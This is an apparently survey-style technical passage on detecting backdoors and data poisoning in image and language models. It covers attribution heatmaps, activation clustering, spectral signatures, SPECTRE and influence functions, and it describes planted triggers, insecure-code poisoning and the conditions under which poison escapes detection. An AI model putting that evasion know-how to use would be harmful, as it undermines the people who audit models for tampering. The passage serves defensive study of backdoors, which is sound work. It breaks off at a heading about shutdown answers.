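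LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs on altered inputs, so they work without gradients or access to the weights. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), hides random parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum, whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each part's score is the average change in the output when that part is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts.

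Suppose a trigger has two parts with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the output equals the smaller strength, $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$. The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,3)$.

| Method | Credit to part 1 | Credit to part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| LIME (all four on/off combinations, equally weighted) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither part has any effect alone, so SHAP splits the credit between them. The gradient methods credit only part 1 because a small change in part 2 would not matter. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". But an investigator who took the gradient scores literally would test part 1 by itself and see no effect.

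SHAP's scores are the only ones of their kind that meet three conditions set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They must add up to the output, be zero for an absent part, and never fall when a part's contribution grows. The user still has to decide what "absent" means, and the scores may change depending on whether a word is deleted, blanked out or replaced with a typical word. Exact SHAP is also impractical for large inputs, since the pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the usual shortcuts, such as sampling combinations or fitting a weighted regression. Integrated gradients needs only about 20 to 300 runs of the network.

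### The horses and the photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents the case that did most for the reputation of heatmaps. It compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as statistics and then applies a linear rule. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

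The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it among the units in proportion to what each contributed. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers removed it from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified it as a horse. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so good test accuracy did not reveal the problem, and nobody had noticed it for almost a decade.

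Individual heatmaps first revealed the tag, but few people will study thousands of them, so the researchers automated part of the work with a procedure called SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a category, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with strong similarities within them and weak ones between them. A person then inspects a few groups. The horse pictures fell into four groups: horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, hurdles and other riding equipment, and a tag on a wide picture.

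SpRAy also found a flaw in the deep network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 categories. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

So heatmaps can expose compromised data that nobody suspected, but the conditions here were favourable. A fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so ten random ones include at least one tagged picture with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The tag also appeared in one place, and a copyright notice is obviously not part of a horse. A backdoor's trigger may be absent from every picture the investigator has, and then there are no heatmaps highlighting it for clustering to group.

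One of the conditions that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is that two networks with identical outputs on every input should get identical explanations. LRP found a real flaw even though it fails this reasonable-sounding condition.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

Heatmaps can look convincing even when they are misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. A heatmap that is useful for debugging should change as the model loses what it learned.

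Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which measures how the output depends on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, kept producing almost the same picture as layers lost their trained weights, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of its signed scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in a test picture stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their weights. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the damaged network for a working one.

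The second test is relevant to mislabeled data. The researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. If a heatmap looks much the same when all the labels are random, it can hardly reveal that some labels were wrong. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model.

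*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the pictures used. In its new tasks, each picture contained several objects, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their results looked different for a random network. This correction seems fair, since a picture with a single object leaves little else to highlight. It weakens the case against guided backpropagation but doesn't make visual inspection any safer.

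### Finding a shortcut without being told what it is

In the original LIME experiment, people examined a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. More than a third trusted it before seeing any explanations, and substantially fewer did afterwards. *Why Should I Trust You?* presents this as evidence that explanations give insight, but the sample was small, and a little under half of the participants had mentioned snow before seeing an explanation.

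Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand and knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, they added one of three signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They counted a model as flawed if it moved more than 85% of the images it had assigned to other classes into the marked class once the signal was added. For a clean model, this figure had to stay below 10% for every signal.

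They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For flawed models that estimated bone age from tagged X-rays, heatmaps from four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. The methods could therefore find a visible tag when the image had one, but they did much worse with the blur.

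False alarms were also a serious problem. Heatmaps from clean models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. On the dog pictures, plain gradients scored higher for the clean model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71), so a bright spot on the tag was no evidence that the model used it.

The researchers also compared flawed and clean models on images without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the heatmaps gave no useful warning. This evidence is harder to interpret than the rest because the heatmaps did differ between the models, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays for three of the four methods. But a user with one model has nothing to compare, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't identify a hospital tag as the cause.

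A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, tested the practical value of explanations more directly. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible false signals. One group saw explanations from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Another saw explanations from TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user supplies through examples. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

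| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Without a warning, explanations moved people from approving of the flawed model to being undecided about it, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group that used TCAV clearly rejected it.

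A user can do more with an explanation if they already suspect a particular flaw. Someone who suspects the hospital tag can select X-rays that have one, request the heatmap for the class associated with it, and erase the tag to see whether the prediction changes. Someone without that suspicion may look only at X-rays without tags, where the flawed model has to use something else. Even if they come across a tagged X-ray, they have to pick out the tag from everything else in the heatmap and rule out a false alarm. TCAV depends even more on prior knowledge, because the user must name the concept before running the test.

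*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. Explanations of the horse classifier are certainly one example. I think much of the difference comes from how often the shortcut appears in the available images.

### Planted triggers in image networks

Backdoors offer a stricter test because the researchers know what they planted. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorted images into 1,000 classes. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face; four used a visual style, such as a jaguar pattern; and four used an ordinary object, such as a fork. The patch and style triggers worked on 82 to 100% of test images, and the object triggers worked on 31 to 43%.

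The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch. They scored each heatmap automatically by its correlation with the patch's true location, averaging over 100 pictures for each of two networks. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. LIME and sampled Shapley values did slightly better on average, but only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, beat it consistently. The scoring may be a little harsh. If a network recognises the smiley face by its mouth, a faithful heatmap should highlight only the mouth, but it would score lower for omitting the rest.

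People took part only in the second experiment, which used no heatmaps. Seven existing methods and two new ones synthesised or selected images that pushed the network towards the backdoor's target class, so the investigator needed no picture containing the trigger. The researchers showed these images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

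These people knew that a trigger existed and saw it among the options, and the methods started from the correct target class. A real investigator would have none of this help. Still, synthesis can search for a trigger that is missing from the data, which no heatmap can do.

### Highlighting words in language models

In text, a heatmap highlights words or tokens instead of pixels. A language model's attention weights can be displayed this way, but researchers have disagreed about whether they explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly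 in a further test. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) is more practical for an investigator, arguing that anyone who wants to find the words that mattered may as well use a method designed for that.

Those methods can fail on text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted word shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers, including BERT, an early language model. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that researchers had considered too simplistic worked very well on BERT. An investigator who picks a method by reputation could therefore miss a planted word even when it appears in the text.

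When a model writes a long answer, the investigator has to choose which output token to explain. If a backdoor makes a coding assistant write insecure code, the vulnerability may lie in a single function name halfway through. The probability of that name depends on both the prompt and all the code the model has already written, so the explanation may assign much of the importance to the earlier code and little to the trigger.

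A test from October 2026 suggests that attribution locates added material better than missing material. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods to sparse-autoencoder features in a language model. They checked the scores by removing or steering features and measuring the change in the model's output. On pairs of texts that differed only slightly, attribution located inserted sentiment with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deletions it scored 0.520. A trigger phrase is an insertion, so these results suggest that attribution would locate it better than a trigger that depends on something being absent. Xie and Al-Moubayed also warn that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an experiment on the model.

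*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tries to reduce the need for a prior suspicion by applying an idea close to SpRAy's to classifiers that take both an image and text. It measures how much of each prediction comes from the image, the text and their interaction, and flags inputs with an unusual breakdown. A planted line of text naming a site raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. At one threshold, the method detected 81.0% of text shortcuts, with false positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. The test groups were small, with 10 to 15 inputs each before filtering. The method can only flag a shortcut if it appears in an input that someone checks.

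*UNMASK* (2026) starts from the training data instead. A language model reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task, so the user doesn't have to think of the shortcut first. The model writes each pattern as a rule that a program can check on any text, and later steps edit texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier. This suits common shortcuts better than rare poison, because the model looks for patterns that recur within a batch. At the rate of 1 in 3,000 that Casper and colleagues used for their patches, about 97% of 100-example batches would contain no poisoned examples.

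## Finding poisoned examples by the internal activity they cause

An investigator who has both the training set and the trained model can look for poisoned examples by running every example through the model and comparing the activations. Reading random batches of the training text seldom finds poisoned examples when they are rare. A model with a backdoor has to respond differently when the trigger is present, so poisoned examples may have unusual activations even if their text looks ordinary. The investigator doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the poisoned examples already contain it.

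### Splitting each class into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The method is based on the idea that a backdoored classifier gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. In one test, the poisoned examples were stop signs with a sticker, labeled as speed limits. The network classifies a real speed-limit sign using the features of a speed-limit sign, but it classifies a poisoned one using the features of a stop sign together with the sticker.

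The investigator trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. They group the examples by label, compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, and split each group in two with k-means. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

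K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, so the investigator still has to work out whether either cluster is poisoned. One clue is their relative size, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, much like the most uneven clean classes. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the network without one cluster and using it to classify the examples they had left out. On handwritten digits, the new network gave most clean examples the label they already had, but it assigned at least 90% of the poisoned ones to the class they originally came from.

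When a tenth of the digits were poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on movie reviews, where the poisoned examples were positive reviews labeled negative, each ending with a made-up signature. The common words in the smaller cluster included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", so an investigator would also have learned the trigger. These tests were easy, though, because poisoned examples made up about a tenth or more of a class.

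Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the activations don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), some clean sets of images split into more distinct clusters than sets that included backdoor images. But the backdoors in that test came from ordinary training, and deliberate poisoning might leave clearer traces.

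### The direction of greatest variance

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) give every example a score instead of sorting examples into two clusters. They also train a network on the suspect data and take one class at a time. Let $h_i$ be the activations of example $i$ in a late layer and $\bar h$ their average over the class. Subtracting the average centres the activations. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then gives the direction $v$ along which the centred activations vary most. The outlier score of an example is its squared projection onto that direction:

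$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the investigator believes that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, they remove the highest-scoring $1.5\varepsilon$ fraction of its examples and retrain the network on the rest.

This can work because a small group far from the others adds a lot of variance. Suppose the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ within both the clean and the poisoned group, and the averages of the two groups are a distance $\Delta$ apart. Along the line between the averages, the variance of the whole class is

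$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

The class average lies nearer to the larger group. The mean score is therefore $\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2\Delta^2$ for clean examples and $\sigma^2+(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2$ for poisoned ones, provided that $v$ points along this line. With $\sigma^2=1$, this gives:

| Poisoned share | Shift Δ | Variance added | Mean score, clean | Mean score, poisoned |
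|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 91.25 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 100.80 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 26 | 26 |

With 5% poison and a shift of 10, the variance rises from 1 to 5.75 and the poisoned examples are easy to pick out. With a shift of 1, the poison adds only about 0.05 to the variance, which is too little to distinguish from noise. In a class of 5,000 examples with 64 activations each, chance alone would raise the variance along some direction to about 1.24.

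If only 0.1% of the examples are poisoned, the poisoned ones lie as far out as before, but they are too few to determine the direction of greatest variance, so the method would probably score the class along a different direction. If 50% are poisoned, the direction is easy to find, but neither the poisoned nor the clean examples are outliers.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if $\Delta^2\ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the largest variance of either group in any direction. With $\sigma^2=1$, this guarantee requires a shift of at least about 11 at 5% poison and about 24 at 1%. Smaller shifts may also work, as in the example, but rarer poison has to move the activations further.

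In the main tests, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in one CIFAR-10 class. One round of deletion left at most 7 of the 500. It usually left few or none of the 250, although in the worst case 57 remained. After retraining, the network gave images with the trigger the attacker's label about as rarely as a clean network did. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, presumably because the network amplifies the trigger as it learns to rely on it.

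The method may remove poison, but it deletes the highest-scoring examples from every class even if the dataset is clean. An investigator therefore can't tell from the deletion alone whether the dataset was poisoned.

Published poisoning rates also need careful reading, because the poison's share of its class is what matters. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that if poison with one label makes up a share $p$ of the whole dataset, and that class originally made up a share $q$, then the poison makes up $p/(q+p)$ of the enlarged class. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 in this way makes the poison half of the target class, so it is no longer a minority. The 500 images that Tran and colleagues added equaled only 1% of the dataset.

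### SPECTRE and the variation among clean examples

The worked example assumed that clean activations vary equally in every direction, but real activations don't. Suppose clean pictures of birds have a variance of 9 along a direction that represents the background. This exceeds the variance of 5.75 along the poison's direction, so the method scores the pictures by their backgrounds.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the signal from poison often lies in directions with little variance. They correct for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the background direction falls from 9 to 1, while the variance in the poison direction stays at 5.75 and becomes the largest.

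This whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean examples, but we don't know which examples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class would also reduce the variance along the poison direction to 1. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of outliers can't distort much. When each example has thousands of activations, such an estimate needs far more examples than a class contains, so SPECTRE first determines how many directions to keep and keeps those with the most variance.

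SPECTRE then scores several directions together, since poison may not shift every example in the same one. If $\tilde h_i$ are the whitened activations and $\tilde\Sigma$ is their covariance, the score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^{\top}Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the score weights all directions equally, and as $\alpha$ grows it depends more on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$.

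The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger. It gives the attack success rate after the defender deletes the suspicious images and retrains the model.

| Poisoned images in the class | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

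With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed clean images and left the poison in place. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250, so the result seems to depend on details such as the trigger and the pair of classes. The clustering figures may be somewhat unfair because Hayase and colleagues deleted only a random selection from the suspicious cluster.

SPECTRE did very well in its developers' tests, but *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) concludes that it is not robust on every dataset tested. Rescaling also can't help much if the network hardly distinguishes poisoned from clean examples. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images in most tests, even when the defender knew which class to search.

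### Tests on language models that write or describe code

Much of the recent evidence on language models comes from small models for code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures with CodeBERT and CodeT5 on describing what code does. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 100% even with 1% of the data poisoned.

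The method's usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In those scenarios, better settings lowered the attack success rate by about 42 percentage points on average. In one case with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with better ones. The number of directions is an important setting because code varies so much that poisoned examples may not all shift in the same direction. Low and high poisoning rates needed different settings. Le and colleagues could measure which settings worked because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but an investigator knows neither the trigger nor how much of the data is poisoned.

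They also found that the fraction of poisoned examples removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived. This may be because survival depends on the number left behind, as the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest. A filter that catches 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents still leaves 500.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested methods for detecting poison that has no trigger. Each training example paired a description with Python code, and the poisoned examples had insecure code that did the same job as the secure version. Improta fine-tuned three models and compared spectral signatures with Semgrep, which scans code for known insecure patterns without using a model. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that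 are flagged). A perfect score is 1.

| Poisoned share | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

I doubt Improta's reading of the rising scores for CodeT5+ as a sign that spectral signatures work better when there is more poison. The method flagged about a tenth of the examples each time, and flagging at random gives a precision equal to the poisoned share. Precision for CodeT5+ was 14% at 5% poison and 50% at 20%, which is 2.8 and 2.5 times chance. It rose because more of the examples were poisoned, not because the detector improved.

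The test may also have been close to impossible, because it used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description, and the poisoning left the descriptions unchanged. Activation clustering, which used the last hidden layer, did little better, with a best F1 score of 0.40. On clean data, its false positive rate ranged from about 1% to 61%, depending on the model and the clustering algorithm.

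These models are tiny by current standards; CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters. Researchers have adapted clustering to the hidden states of larger models, but *GradSentry* (2026), which tests Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, treats that approach as a baseline. It describes a method that clusters the gradients of individual examples as the state of the art. Data attribution also uses these gradients.

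### Text without classes

Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on three assumptions: poisoned examples are a minority, they shift the activations in a common direction, and the investigator can group each example with others that should resemble it. A classifier's labels supply these groups, but open-ended text has no such labels. Each token also has its own activations, so the investigator must choose which ones represent the document. If all documents go into one group, the direction of greatest variance will probably reflect their language or topic rather than the poisoning.

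Both methods still worked in early tests on mixed groups, where Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets". Chen and colleagues suspect that clustering still worked because a network doesn't have to distinguish a 7 from a 9 when they share a label, so differences within the class stay small. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models. A language model predicts the next word better if it keeps track of topic, language and style, so clean examples will probably differ a great deal however they are grouped.

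Activation-based detection may remain difficult even when the texts being compared are closely matched. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates the difficulties in a poisoned chat model, using 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones with similar syntax. It notes that real data would be noisier and more diverse.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, at least allows grouping by task. But *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that affects a whole task, for example by making a model mention a certain animal whenever it writes a short verse. Its training sets contained 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from another task. Grouping these by task would put the poisoned examples in a separate group, with no clean majority to stand out from. In one large group, they would make up only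 1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the examples, but they might differ from the rest in the same way that any task differs from the others.

Sun and colleagues assume no access to the fine-tuning data, so they try to identify the affected task by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. Comparing the models' hidden states identified the task no better than comparing their output probabilities.

Pretraining data is harder still because the poisoned share can be very small. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues compromised, it was as low as 0.00016% of the tokens. If the share of poisoned examples were the same, the condition that Tran and colleagues proved would require a shift of about 1,900 times the standard deviation within each group. The assumption that poisoned examples are a minority can also fail in the opposite way, if every example passes on a trait that no reader can see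 in it.

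## Tracing a behaviour back to the training examples behind it

Clustering and outlier scores can pick out examples that differ from the rest before anyone knows what the poison does. An investigator who has already seen the model misbehave can use data attribution, which starts from the bad output and looks for the training examples that made it more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining the model without each example in turn as the gold standard. That is infeasible, so most methods estimate the result.

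### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They estimate how the model's weights would shift if one example counted very slightly more in training, and extrapolate from that to the effect of removing it.

Training looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. The minimum moves by some small amount $\Delta$, and at the new minimum

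$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta)=0$$

If $\Delta$ is small, the first term is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The second term is about $\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Every example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. To get the effect on a behaviour $f$, such as the probability of the bad output, one multiplies the shift by the gradient of $f$:

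$$\text{change in } f \text{ if } z \text{ is removed}\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient of $L$ describes how the example pulls on the weights, and the gradient of $f$ describes which changes in the weights affect the behaviour. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples, since the same pull moves the weights further in directions that have less effect on those examples' loss.

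### A model that learns an average

The simplest model to try this on has one weight, $\theta$, and learns the mean of some numbers by minimising $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$. Suppose the data are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the 6 is poison. The model learns $\theta=2$. The gradient for the 6 is $2-6=-4$ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated change in $\theta$ from removing the 6 is $\frac15\times(-4)=-0.8$. Retraining without the 6 gives $\theta=1$, so the true change is $-1$.

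With two sixes, the estimate is further off:

| Data | Removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | the 6 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | one 6 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | both sixes | −1.2 | −2 |

The estimate for removing both sixes is the sum of the estimates for removing each one. Each of those estimates assumes that the other 6 stays in the data and limits the change, although both are being removed. Removing poisoned examples together therefore has a larger effect than their separate scores suggest. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposes adding a second-order term to the approximation to account for this, and found that it improved the match with the true effects in linear models. In the example, a second-order term changes the estimate from −1.2 to −1.68.

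The scores still rank the examples correctly. Removing a 1 from the second dataset raises the mean by an estimated 0.4, so both sixes stand out as the examples that pull the mean up. An investigator who only wants a list of suspicious examples may not mind that the scores are too small.

For an average, the error is also small when poison is rare. Removing $k$ of $n$ examples changes the mean by $n/(n-k)$ times the estimate, so with 0.1% poison the estimate is off by only about 0.1%. But language models don't behave like averages. When a corpus contains more poisoned documents than a backdoor needs, each one may score near zero even if together they are the backdoor's only cause.

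### Two tests on small models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss usually has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then be unusable unless researchers add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal. Koh and Liang checked the result on an image network with 2,616 weights. They took the 100 training images with the largest estimated effect on one test image, removed each in turn, continued training and measured the change in loss. The estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured changes, which is encouraging, but the network was tiny.

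Koh and Liang also showed how the method can expose a flaw in a dataset. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The full data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Reading its weights did not help much, since 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children left in the training data ranked highest, each with 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient.

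The fault in this dataset was that the records of 20 children were missing, not that any record was false. An influence function can't score a missing example. The influence function led to the right part of the data, but a person still had to work out what was wrong with it.

Another test did not start from a bad output. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same email. Checking the emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first or picking them at random. However, the wrong labels were scattered at random. When poisoned examples all train the model towards the same behaviour, removing one should have less effect on how well the model predicts it, because the others still train that behaviour.

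### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with $p$ weights has $p^2$ entries. For 13 billion weights that is about $1.7\times10^{20}$, which makes the matrix far too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ iteratively. Once an investigator has this product for a bad output, scoring a training example takes only its gradient and one dot product. But the approximation may take thousands of steps, and it must be repeated for each new output.

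*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. It used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. For each layer, EK-FAC combines two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then uses measured gradients to correct the scale along each resulting direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, whereas EK-FAC stores about 3 million. Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model and can then reuse it for every output they want to explain.

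Computing the gradients of the training examples for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining did. One shortcut is to search only the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the output, but this misses any influential text that uses different words. Grosse and colleagues therefore also compressed the gradients of many outputs to fit in memory together, so they could compute each training gradient once and compare it with all the output gradients. They still searched only part of the corpus, at least 10 million sequences in most experiments.

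TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian and follows the training run instead. A training step on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, which lowers the loss on an output $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. TracIn adds up this quantity over saved copies of the model:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_t)$$

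It needs checkpoints from the training run, which a developer may have kept but someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) keeps a version of the Hessian but first uses random projection to shrink every gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves the products between gradients and makes the matrix small enough to invert.

### Science fiction behind an answer about being shut down

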